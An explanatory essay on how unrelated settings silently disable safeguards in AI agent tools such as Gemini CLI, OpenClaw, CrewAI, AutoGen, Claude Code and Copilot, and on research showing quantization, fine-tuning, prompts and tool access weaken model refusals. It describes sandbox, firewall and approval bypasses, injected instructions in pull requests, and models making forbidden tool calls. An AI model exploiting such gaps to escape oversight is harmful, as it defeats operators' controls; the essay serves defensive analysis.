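The three shortcuts have sensible reasons: programs on the same machine usually belong to its owner, a scanner that restarts is back within a minute, and a nightly import shouldn't wait until morning for an answer. But the administrator can trigger the first by putting a proxy in front of the site, the second by moving the site to a server without the scanner, and the third by scheduling the import for the night, although none of these changes makes the uploads safer.

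AI agents are particularly exposed to this fault because much of their protection comes from asking a person or running commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Automated builds often have no sandbox and no one to ask.

### Folder trust in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is Google's counterpart to Claude Code. A project folder can hold its own settings for the program, such as environment variables and tool servers to connect to, so opening a stranger's folder is risky. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a feature that asks the user about each new folder before loading these settings. If the user declines, the program ignores the folder's settings and variables, doesn't connect to tool servers, and asks before every tool call.

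According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), versions of Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 automatically trusted the folder in headless runs, where there is no user to ask. This did little harm when a company was building its own code. But some projects run the agent on pull requests, which are proposed changes, so part of the folder may have been written by a stranger. Malicious variables there could lead Gemini CLI to run an attacker's code on the build machine. According to Novee Security, quoted in The Hacker News, this happened before the agent's sandbox had started, so the sandbox gave no protection. A Novee researcher was one of two people credited with reporting the flaw.

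The flaw, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists as CVE-2026-12537, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Moving a job from a laptop to a build server caused a safeguard flip only for developers who had turned on Trusted Folders, which the current manual lists as off by default. Other developers weren't asked whether to trust a folder on either machine, which is a weak default rather than a safeguard flip.

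The same advisory covers a second fault. The option `--yolo` approves tool calls without asking, and before version 0.39.1 it also made Gemini CLI ignore any detailed list of permitted tools in the user's settings. Gemini CLI could then run any command, even if the list allowed only the harmless command `echo`. Google had recommended a strict list for jobs that sort bug reports from the public, which could contain hostile instructions to the model.

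The `--yolo` option determines whether a person has to approve a command, while the list determines which commands may run at all. Anyone who types `--yolo` knows they are giving something up, but an operator who wrote a strict list and then added the option because nobody would be there to approve anything had not asked to drop the list.

Claude Code makes a similar distinction in different terms. Its allow rules only approve actions in advance and have no effect in the mode that bypasses permission checks, while its deny rules block actions in every mode. A list of allowed commands therefore won't confine the agent in bypass mode, which the documentation explains but users coming from Gemini CLI may not expect.

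### What Gemini CLI users had to change

Google fixed both faults in version 0.39.1, in the preview version 0.40.0-preview.3, and in version 0.1.22 of the companion action that runs Gemini CLI inside GitHub's automated jobs. The fix deliberately broke some existing workflows, and what their owners had to do depended on the workflow:

- If it handles only trusted input, such as pull requests from known collaborators, the owner sets a variable that declares the folder trusted.
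- If it handles untrusted input, the owner first follows Google's advice on hardening the workflow, then sets the same variable.
- If it names a particular version of Gemini CLI, the owner has to upgrade, because only workflows without a named version receive the latest one automatically.
- If it combines `--yolo` with a list of permitted tools, the owner may have to add tools to the list. OSV warns that such workflows "may fail silently" otherwise.

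The first two leave the same line in the file, so a later reader can't tell whether anyone did the hardening. An owner in a hurry can also restore the old behaviour by setting the variable. The change is still an improvement, because someone now has to declare the folder trusted.

The instructions are not entirely consistent. The variable is GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in the advisory but GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in the manual. According to the advisory, an unrevised workflow will run without its folder's settings, whereas the manual describes an error that stops the run, but only when Trusted Folders is on. Stopping is probably better, because a run that ignores the whole settings file avoids its risks but also loses any restrictions it contains.

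### Approval dialogs that Claude Code can't show

Claude Code has a milder version of the same problem. An organisation's central settings can include commands that run on developers' machines, or options that weaken the sandbox. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the developer to approve such settings before applying them, and exits if the developer refuses. A non-interactive run can't show the approval dialog, so Claude Code applies the settings "for that run only". It doesn't record them as approved, and asks for approval in the next interactive session.

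A build server may never have an interactive session. Each run fetches and applies the settings again, so settings applied "for that run only" can take effect in every run for a year.

Besides builds, Anthropic counts sessions in the VS Code extension's chat panel and the desktop app's Code tab as non-interactive, even though a person is sitting at the screen. For commands that manage plugins, the classification can depend on where the output goes. If such a command prints to a terminal but can't read from a keyboard, Claude Code normally withholds the new settings. If the user also redirects the output to a file, the run becomes non-interactive and the settings apply.

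This is much less dangerous than the Gemini CLI flaw because the settings come from the organisation's own administrators. The dialog protects against an administrator's mistake or a stolen administrator account, and both are rarer than a hostile pull request. Withholding the settings could also weaken security, because the same delivery may contain the list of denied commands. A build that blocked an unapproved audit script might then run without that list.

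### Local connections in OpenClaw

A program that can't ask anyone may instead check where a request came from. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that can work with a user's files, run terminal commands and move data between applications. According to Auth0's *Securing OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger's project was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026.

OpenClaw's *gateway*, the component that accepts connections, automatically trusted connections from its own machine, which arrive from a *loopback* address such as 127.0.0.1. Many operators put a *reverse proxy* such as nginx in front of such programs, often to add encryption. The proxy receives requests from outside and forwards them. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, every forwarded request arrives from a loopback address, whoever sent it.

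On 26 January, O'Reilly (2026) reported in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* that the gateway classed all outside connections as local when it ran behind a proxy the operator had not listed in the `trustedProxies` setting. Those connections might then skip sign-in, and the gateway could approve a new device without asking the owner. A gateway exposed directly would have kept the sign-in check for outsiders, so adding a local proxy for encryption without listing it could switch that check off.

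The repair uses the headers in which proxies usually record a visitor's address:

```
if the request has forwarding headers:
    if the sender is a listed proxy:
        local = the address in the headers is this machine
    else:
        local = no
else:
    local = the sender's address is this machine
```

The gateway now also rejects these unlisted proxied connections if sign-in is off, with an error listing the settings to correct. But the last branch is still a guess, because the gateway would treat a proxy as a local program if the proxy added neither of the two headers the gateway looks for.

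The merged change, from orlyjamie (O'Reilly's user name) and Steinberger, also added a warning to OpenClaw's security audit. It appears whenever the gateway listens only on loopback, its control page is on and the list of proxies is empty. Those are the defaults, so people with no proxy get the warning too. The audit examines only the settings, which don't show whether a proxy exists. Users who see the warning when it doesn't apply to them may well ignore it after they add a proxy.

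### The same guess elsewhere in OpenClaw

The January fix did not cover a plugin for the messaging service BlueBubbles. The plugin has a *webhook*, an address where the service delivers new messages, which the operator can protect with a password. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), the plugin treated any request from a loopback address as authenticated. If the plugin was behind a local proxy, outsiders could therefore send it fake messages without the password, and the assistant might act on them. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, and version 2026.2.12 removed the exemption.

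A different fault affected operators who did configure their proxy. In OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode, the proxy signs users in and adds each user's name to the request. The gateway verifies that the request came from a listed proxy and accepts the name. It also checks browser requests against a list of websites whose pages may connect to it, but OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) reports that it skipped this check when the requests arrived with proxy headers.

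The check was more important in this mode because a malicious page could make a signed-in visitor's browser open a connection, and the proxy would attach the visitor's identity to it. Cross-site request forgery works the same way against sites that use cookies. The page could then obtain administrator access and read sensitive configuration. The flaw received a severity score of 8.1. Since version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw has checked the origin of every browser connection, whether or not proxy headers are present.

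Trusted-proxy mode also changes device pairing, in which the owner approves each new device. OpenClaw documents that the control page can connect without pairing in this mode, and that the proxy's sign-in policy becomes the effective control. This is reasonable if the policy is strict. However, GitLab's *GHSA-vvgp-4c28-m3jm* (2026) describes how the code also let sessions with the role of a connected device connect without pairing, which should have been required for them.

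| Check | Why OpenClaw skipped it | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in and device approval | Connection came from the same machine | Not given | Change of 26 January 2026 |
| Webhook password | Request came from the same machine | 7.5 | 2026.2.12 |
| Device pairing | Session claimed to be the control page in trusted-proxy mode | 5.4 | 2026.2.25 |
| Browser origin | Request carried proxy headers | 8.1 | 2026.3.11 |

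Four repairs in a little over six weeks suggest that each part of the program determined trust separately, so fixing one part left the others unchanged. OpenClaw's later documentation describes an explicit setting, `allowLoopback`, for trusted-proxy sign-in through a proxy on the same machine. According to the documentation, the setting gives every local process the same trust as the proxy, and operators should enable it only if a firewall blocks direct access from outside.

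### Agent frameworks without Docker

Some checks need a separate component. For example, agents that write and run code often depend on Docker, which runs a program in a *container* that separates it from most of the machine. If Docker is absent, a framework can refuse to run the code or run it with less isolation.

AutoGen is Microsoft's framework for applications in which several agents work together. Microsoft's *document about docker* (2023) explained that AutoGen would run code locally if the Python package for Docker wasn't installed and the developer hadn't set `use_docker`. A developer who installed AutoGen on a new machine and forgot that optional package could therefore end up running code outside a container.

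Microsoft (2024) reversed this in AutoGen 0.2.8, acknowledging that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk. AutoGen now used Docker by default and raised an error if Docker wasn't running. Developers could still choose local execution for one agent, or for all of them with a single environment variable. AutoGen also skipped the extra container when it was already running in one. This exemption is sound for protecting the host machine, but the agent's code then shares a container with AutoGen and any keys stored there.

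A later generation of the framework partly returned to the earlier behavior. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors* describes a function that creates a default code runner, using Docker if it is available and otherwise running code locally with a warning.

CrewAI, another framework for groups of agents, fell back to a weaker sandbox called SandboxPython when its Code Interpreter Tool couldn't reach Docker. CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), a notice from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that code could escape from this sandbox. SandboxPython blocked a list of dangerous Python modules, but the list omitted one that gives access to functions outside Python. An attacker who could influence what the agent read might therefore have been able to run code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275*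 (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.6.

CERT/CC listed a second flaw, CVE-2026-2287, saying that CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checked before every execution and that its documentation described the fallback. The fallback matters more than this dispute, and both sides agree that it followed a failed check. CrewAI conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout, and that "the silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than they expected.

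Under the definition, it is a safeguard flip if an operator moves the agent to a host without Docker, but not if Docker crashes during a run, because no operator has changed a setting. The crash is harder to catch, since a test at start-up would have found the container working.

CrewAI first considered adding clearer warnings and an option to fail closed. By 20 May 2026, it had removed the whole tool, including the Docker sandbox and the fallback, and recommended external sandbox services.

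### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses shell commands can reach. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. On Windows itself, commands run without the sandbox.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, even if the user has turned it on, when a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported. On Linux the sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat, so a team could lose it by switching its builds to a smaller system image that lacks them. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 mentioned a warning in this situation. The October edition doesn't, although Claude Code may still show one.

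Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead. *Strict sandbox mode* prevents Claude from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox, but despite its name, it has no effect if the sandbox never started. An operator who wants every command sandboxed needs both options and an empty list of excluded commands.

A third package, a filter that blocks Unix sockets (a type of local connection), is optional, and the sandbox starts without it. On WSL2, Windows programs start through such a socket, so without the filter a command can start a Windows program on the host even when the sandbox is on.

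Some checks remain when the sandbox is off. Claude Code can approve sandboxed commands automatically, but commands outside the sandbox go through the ordinary permission process. In Manual mode, a person would start seeing prompts again, which would also suggest that something has changed. But if an operator has written broad allow rules because they expected the sandbox to contain any damage, the commands those rules cover run without prompts, and the operator misses that warning.

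### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub's Copilot includes two agents that run in automated jobs. The cloud agent writes code, and the code review agent comments on proposed changes. GitHub puts both behind a firewall by default, to reduce the risk that a hostile instruction or a mistake sends private code to an outside address. Neither agent's firewall works on *self-hosted runners*, the machines that customers supply themselves. GitHub handles the gap in opposite ways:

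| Agent | Self-hosted runner, firewall setting left on |
|---|---|
| Code review | Reviews continue without the firewall |
| Cloud agent | GitHub blocks the agent until someone disables the firewall setting |

GitHub (2026) announced the first of these on 17 July, when it introduced the firewall for code review. Some customers were already running reviews on their own machines, and a block would have stopped those reviews immediately, which probably explains the choice, though GitHub gives no reason. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* describes the cloud agent's behaviour and tells customers to set up their own network controls before disabling the firewall.

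Customers often use their own runners to give an agent access to internal systems, so a leak from one could be worse than a leak from GitHub's machines. The July release also increased the threat by having code review take its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, instead of the branch the change would join. This makes instructions easier to test, as GitHub intended, but it also lets the author of a change write the instructions for reviewing it.

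GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, and that it doesn't cover tool servers or the set-up steps that run before the agent starts. But when the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that lists the address and the command that made the request. A review on a self-hosted runner has no such warnings, so it looks the same as a review in which Copilot never tried to contact a suspicious address.

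If a set-up step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway. A team that configures its own network restrictions in a late step could therefore end up without them because an earlier step couldn't install a package.

In one case, GitHub reduces the function and keeps the protection. An organisation that has disabled GitHub's own runners gets a more limited review. The documentation suggests using self-hosted runners to restore the full review, but reviews on those runners run without the firewall.

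### Settings and verdicts that don't arrive

Claude Code also depends on Anthropic's servers to send the organisation's central settings and decisions about individual actions. If the settings don't arrive, Claude Code continues by default, but if a decision doesn't arrive, it refuses the action.

When a session starts, Claude Code usually opens it while the settings download is still in progress, so for a brief period the session runs without any new restrictions. If a developer is signing in at start-up, it waits for up to five seconds. Anthropic offers an option named `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` that makes Claude Code wait for the download and exit if it fails:

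| Situation | Default | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Download fails, earlier copy on the machine | Continues with most of the earlier settings | Exits |
| Download fails, no earlier copy | Continues without central settings | Exits |
| Session never attempts the download, because of its provider or credential | Continues without central settings | Continues without central settings |

The middle row describes the usual situation for a build system that creates a new machine for every job. Anthropic describes warnings that appear in interactive sessions and the desktop app's Code tab when a download fails, but nobody is watching a headless run.

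If an administrator turns the option on only in the web console, it doesn't cover a new machine's first launch, because it arrives in the same download whose failure it is supposed to catch. To cover that launch, the administrator can also place the option in a protected settings file on the device. After the first successful download, Claude Code keeps a copy of the option and enforces it. The sign-in commands are exempt, since otherwise a user with an expired login could never renew it.

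Anthropic itself can also require the settings for people signed in with a Team or Enterprise login. Claude Code then can't start a session without the settings or a recent copy of them.

Individual actions get stricter treatment. In auto mode, Anthropic's servers can review risky actions as part of the session, and where they don't, Claude Code's own classifier often does. If the review returns no verdict, perhaps because the check timed out or the response was cut short, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed". Claude Code can also deny an action that a customer's script alters after the server has reviewed it, since the server approved something different. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice not to rely on the result of an earlier check.

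### Availability against safety

The usual case for failing open is that an outage is certain and immediate, while the harm is only possible. That comparison leaves out how long each lasts. Let c be the cost per hour of stopping and h the expected harm per hour without the check. Let T_stop be the time until someone repairs a stopped service, and T_open the time until someone notices a missing check. Failing closed is cheaper when

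c × T_stop < h × T_open.

Suppose the file-sharing site loses $500 for every hour without uploads, and unscanned files cause an expected $10 of harm an hour. If uploads stop, users complain at once and the administrator repairs the scanner in two hours, so the outage costs $1,000. If the site fails open and nobody notices for ninety days, the expected harm is $21,600. Failing open is cheaper only if someone notices within 100 hours.

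The figures are invented, and h is usually the hardest to estimate. It can also rise when the check is absent, if an attacker can cause the failure. The inequality still helps sort the real cases.

Denying one unreviewed action disrupts little, because Claude can try something else. Exiting after a failed settings download should also be less disruptive than it seems. A session eligible for the download connects directly to Anthropic and needs the same servers to reach the model, so if they are unreachable, the session couldn't have done much anyway. This option disrupts work mainly when the settings service fails but the model still works, so Anthropic's default is harder to defend for companies that rely on these settings.

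AutoGen is a closer call. Someone trying the framework for the first time may not have Docker and may only be plotting share prices. Microsoft accepted that not all such users were concerned about isolation. For them c is high and h is low, but a company that lets agents process customers' documents gets the same default. The warning in the later version can shorten T_open only if somebody reads it, and in an unattended job people may not check the log until something has gone wrong.

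Copilot's code review probably should have refused to run without its firewall, at least for customers who began using self-hosted runners after July. A pause is tolerable because people can review code themselves while an administrator sorts out the network. Anyone who hadn't read the announcement might never notice that the firewall was missing.

Failing closed also has a less visible drawback. When a safeguard blocks a program, people respond by turning the safeguard off, and the setting they use may affect more than the blocked program. AutoGen's environment variable allows local execution for every agent, including those that would have worked with Docker. A team that disables Copilot's firewall to use its own runners may later move back to GitHub's machines, where the firewall would work, but it will still be off.

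## Model settings that weaken trained refusals

An administrator can check whether Copilot's firewall is on, but no setting shows whether an AI model will refuse a harmful request. The model learns to refuse in training, and this behaviour depends on the same billions of numbers, called *weights*, as everything else it does. A change that saves memory or teaches the model a new task can therefore also alter its refusals.

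The formal definition of a flip treats a safeguard as either on or off. A trained refusal is better described by r(x), the share of harmful requests that the model refuses under configuration x. Suppose the file-sharing site's assistant gets 1,000 harmful requests a month, and switching to a cheaper version of its model lowers r from 0.95 to 0.90. The number of harmful answers doubles from 50 to 100, but an engineer who tries five harmful requests still has a 59% chance of seeing all five refused. Whether this counts as a safeguard flip depends on the refusal rate the operator needs.

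### Quantization

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the model shrinks to about a quarter of its original size.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies on 400 prompts designed to get around refusals. Quantization made Llama-3.2-3B stricter, cutting its compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. It may also have made the model less useful, since refusals of harmless requests written in a similar style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. The other two models showed no significant change on the 400 prompts. In a separate stress test on 562 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful output, as scored by an automated judge, rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after quantization.

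To find the cause, Kaya took the rounding error that quantization adds to each weight and altered it in several ways:

| Error added to Llama-3.2-3B's weights | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 points |
| Half the real error | −5.8 points |
| Real error with its sign reversed | +3.7 points (not significant) |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | −1.1 points (not significant) |

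The random errors were the same size but did not consistently make Llama stricter. They moved it by between −7.3 and +6.5 points and mostly cancelled out. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between quantization methods. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, did not significantly change either Llama or Qwen2.5-3B.

*MOMAT* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that small models lack the spare capacity to absorb the rounding. Quantization raised harmful compliance by 3 to 4 points in a model with seven billion weights (7B) and slightly lowered it in a 13B model. But this doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than both, became stricter.

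Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and quantization format. In nine of them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers improved or stayed within two points of the original. An operator who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine. The milder formats, from 8 bits down to Q4_K_M, changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points.

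Operators can also quantize the *key-value cache*, the model's working record of the conversation so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts, including these:

| Model | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
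| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |

Quantization to 8 or 4 bits had little effect. At 3 bits, Llama refused more prompts overall but answered 12% of those it had previously refused. A higher overall refusal rate can therefore hide new failures to refuse particular requests.

Some tests of weight quantization also found no clear effect on safety. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of prompts at full precision and between 92.4% and 93.7% under four quantization methods. A fifth method broke the model. Its rate of unsafe answers fell to zero, but nearly all its answers were invalid, so the lower rate does not show that the model became safer.

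### Separating a real change from noise

Suppose the file-sharing site's team runs the same 200 harmful prompts through its model before and after quantization. The original refuses 170 (85%) and the quantized copy refuses 160 (80%). Because the prompts are the same, the team can count how many changed in each direction:

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 148 | 22 |
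| **Original complies** | 12 | 18 |

Let b be the 22 refusals lost, c the 12 gained, and n the 200 prompts. The change in the refusal rate is (c − b)/n, or −5 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary with a different sample of prompts, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 0.5) / 200 ≈ 2.9 points.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −10.7 to +0.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the team can't be confident that quantization weakened refusals. The team also can't conclude that quantization was harmless, because a ten-point drop would also fit the data. With 800 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from −7.8 to −2.2 points, which is good evidence of a real fall.

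In Kaya's result for Llama-3.2-3B, 54 of the 400 prompts went from compliance to refusal and 13 went from refusal to compliance. The same formula gives a drop in compliance of 10.3 percentage points, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.1. Kaya's own interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the prompts, is 6.2 to 14.0.

To show that nothing important changed, a team needs a stricter test than whether the interval includes zero. Kaya required the entire 90% interval to lie within five points of zero. In the 200-prompt example, the interval extends to −9.8 points, so the team would need to test more prompts before claiming that the copy was as safe as the original.

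The result on a single prompt is poor evidence of whether a setting weakens refusals. In Kaya's stress test, even 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the overall rates barely moved. The judge can also be wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's harmful output rose by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, though the interval for the second figure is wide (6.0 to 33.4). The confidence interval for a sample of prompts doesn't account for a judge that consistently misses harmful answers.

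### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a customer's own examples, perhaps to teach it a company's style or subject. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat could weaken their refusals even when the examples were harmless, general questions and answers.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions, then measured its unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Some runs updated every weight, while others used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

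| Training | Unsafe answers | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

An operator should be able to catch the most dramatic result fairly easily, because the model also lost much of its general knowledge. The last row is more worrying because the MMLU score fell by only about three points. Results also varied by model. With the same 5,000 examples and LoRA, the share of unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

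Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model able to recognise harm but disrupts the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Training on only ten safety examples after a 100-example run also reduced unsafe answers to zero. Both results fit their explanation better than the idea that the model had lost the ability to recognise harm.

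The content of the training examples also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested two models on 440 unsafe requests and found more harmful compliance after every ordinary fine-tuning run. When they instead trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same harmless questions, harmful compliance rose much less. They also repeated each run with five random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. A team that trains one model and tests it once can't see this variation.

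Later work suggests the original finding is less universal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used 1,840 unsafe prompts and chose training settings that improved the model's performance on a real task, as a customer would. After LoRA training on school maths, harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen-3-4B. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the automated judge rated 48.7% of the Qwen model's answers harmful, but the model had learned to answer with single letters, and the judge labelled many of those meaningless replies unsafe.

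*RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports substantial safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same maths collection. The results may differ because the training settings and tests differed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, after maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer on one benchmark and less safe on another. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harm increased with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and suggests a lower rate as a simple precaution.

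### System prompts and chat templates

The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) varied the last few sentences of this prompt for six models that were leading in February 2026 but have since been superseded. One version reminded the model to check that each action was authorised. Another encouraged it to use its tools proactively, as an operator might do to get fuller answers. They then measured how often the model avoided every forbidden tool call, such as a request for confidential records.

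| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Much of the variation comes from how often the models used tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, so it could not have made a forbidden call in those runs. DeepSeek improved under encouragement because it made fewer calls, and the researchers could not explain the drop.

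Each percentage comes from about 756 runs, but only 84 distinct requests, each run nine times, so the published confidence intervals are too narrow. Most of the differences remained significant, however, when the researchers kept only one run of each request.

A *chat template* is the pattern of markers that separates the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. A program that runs a downloaded model has to supply the right one. A wrong template could plausibly weaken refusals, because the model learned to refuse in conversations laid out in a particular way. Fraser and colleagues list templates among the factors that affect safety scores, but the evidence for templates alone is weaker than for system prompts. The date in a template could also cause results to vary, and Kaya kept it constant for Llama so that runs would be comparable.

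### Access to tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight downloadable models the same harmful tasks as plain conversation and with tools. They added the changes in stages, which shows where refusals began to fall. These are the refusal rates for two of the models:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
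| Plain conversation | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Agent instructions, no tools | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools available, but told to answer in prose | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Tools available and told to act | 9.6% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to refusals. Making the tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, and telling the models to act lowered them further. The researchers could still read from the models' internal states whether a request was harmful, so the models still detected harm but seemed to need a stronger signal of it before refusing. Part of the difference in refusals between the conversations and the other tests may come from measurement, because an automated judge scored the conversations while a program checked the other tests for particular tool calls.

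Tools that only look things up can have a similar effect. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or web search. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web search agents. Adding safety instructions to that agent raised refusals to 77%. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and 89% with the same web search agent. The researchers suggest that retrieved text itself changes how a model responds, since more accurate or deeper searches made little difference.

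Not every agent design has a large effect. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran 60,112 evaluations of six leading models, either through direct calls or inside one of three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Two of the scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than two points. These tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, so they don't contradict the results on harmful requests. Averaging also masked opposite changes in individual models. Under the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on the flattery test, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better.

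### Safety tests on a different configuration

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B perform almost identically on a conversational safety test, but when they are connected to files, one refuses 78% of harmful tasks and the other refuses fewer than 10%. A company that relied on the conversational test to choose between them could unknowingly give the less safe model access to its customers' files. Adding tools also increases the threat, because a harmful tool call can delete or send a file immediately, whereas someone still has to act on a harmful answer.

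The developer's safety results may come from a full-precision model with a different system prompt and no tools. An operator who uses a 4-bit copy, fine-tunes it and adds web search has made three changes. Most of these studies measured one change at a time, so adding their effects together would be guesswork. An external content filter may catch some of the answers the model no longer refuses, but the operator needs to test the final setup to find out how often the model refuses.

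## How often unrelated settings switch off safeguards

A list of known cases shows that unrelated settings can switch off safeguards, but not how often they do. "How often" can also mean at least three different things:

- The *link rate* is the share of setting-safeguard pairs in which some change to the setting causes a flip.
- The *exposure rate* is the share of deployments in which a setting currently has a value that causes a flip.
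- The *incident share* is the share of security incidents that happened because of a flip.

Suppose the file-sharing software has 10 safeguards and 20 settings, not counting the safeguards' own switches. That makes 200 pairs to examine. Suppose also that the only link is between the storage region and the malware scan. This one fault produces three different figures. The link rate is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If 400 of the vendor's 1,000 customers store their files in the southern region, the exposure rate is 40%. If those 1,000 customers had 50 security incidents last year, and one began with an infected file that the scanner would have caught, the incident share is 2%.

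The link rate also depends on the starting configuration. Someone who changed one setting at a time from a common build of curl would have missed the link behind its certificate flaw, because the flaw needed three conditions at once.

No published study seems to have measured any of the three rates. The closest evidence is about misconfiguration in general, links between ordinary settings, and how many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure.

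### Links between settings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems*, studied 16 widely used systems for cloud computing and data processing. They searched the manuals for places where the text on one setting mentioned another, then checked each candidate against the source code. They found 521 dependencies, with at least one in every system:

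| Type | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One setting decides whether another has any effect | 263 |
| Value relationship | One setting limits the values another may take | 163 |
| Default value | One setting supplies another's default | 56 |
| Behavioural | Several settings jointly determine one operation | 23 |
| Overwrite | One setting's value replaces another's | 16 |

Control and default value dependencies, which caused the file-sharing site's missing scanner and password limit, are evidently normal engineering practice. Programs also seldom warn users about them, since only 13 of the control dependencies came with any check or message.

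The 16 systems have 5,313 settings, which form about 1.2 million pairs within the same system. Of the 521 dependencies, 424 are between settings in the same system, so roughly one pair in 2,800 has a documented dependency.

That is an underestimate, because manuals leave out many dependencies. Chen and colleagues wrote a program, cDep, that looks for dependencies in code, and ran it on eight of the systems. The manuals for those eight had yielded 313 dependencies. cDep found 275 of those and another 448, nearly all undocumented. But even if the true number across all 16 systems were three times the documented one, only about one pair in 900 would have a dependency.

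The link rate of about 0.1% may not apply to safeguards, because most of the settings behind it control things like memory, timeouts and storage folders, and many of the links do no harm. A sign-in check has to work with every plugin, proxy and client, which probably gives it more chances to fail than a memory limit has. Xu reports in *Hardening Cloud and Datacenter Systems against Misconfigurations* that people often misconfigure even the mechanisms meant to help a system survive failures. The rate for safeguards could easily be ten times the rate for ordinary settings, but it could also be lower.

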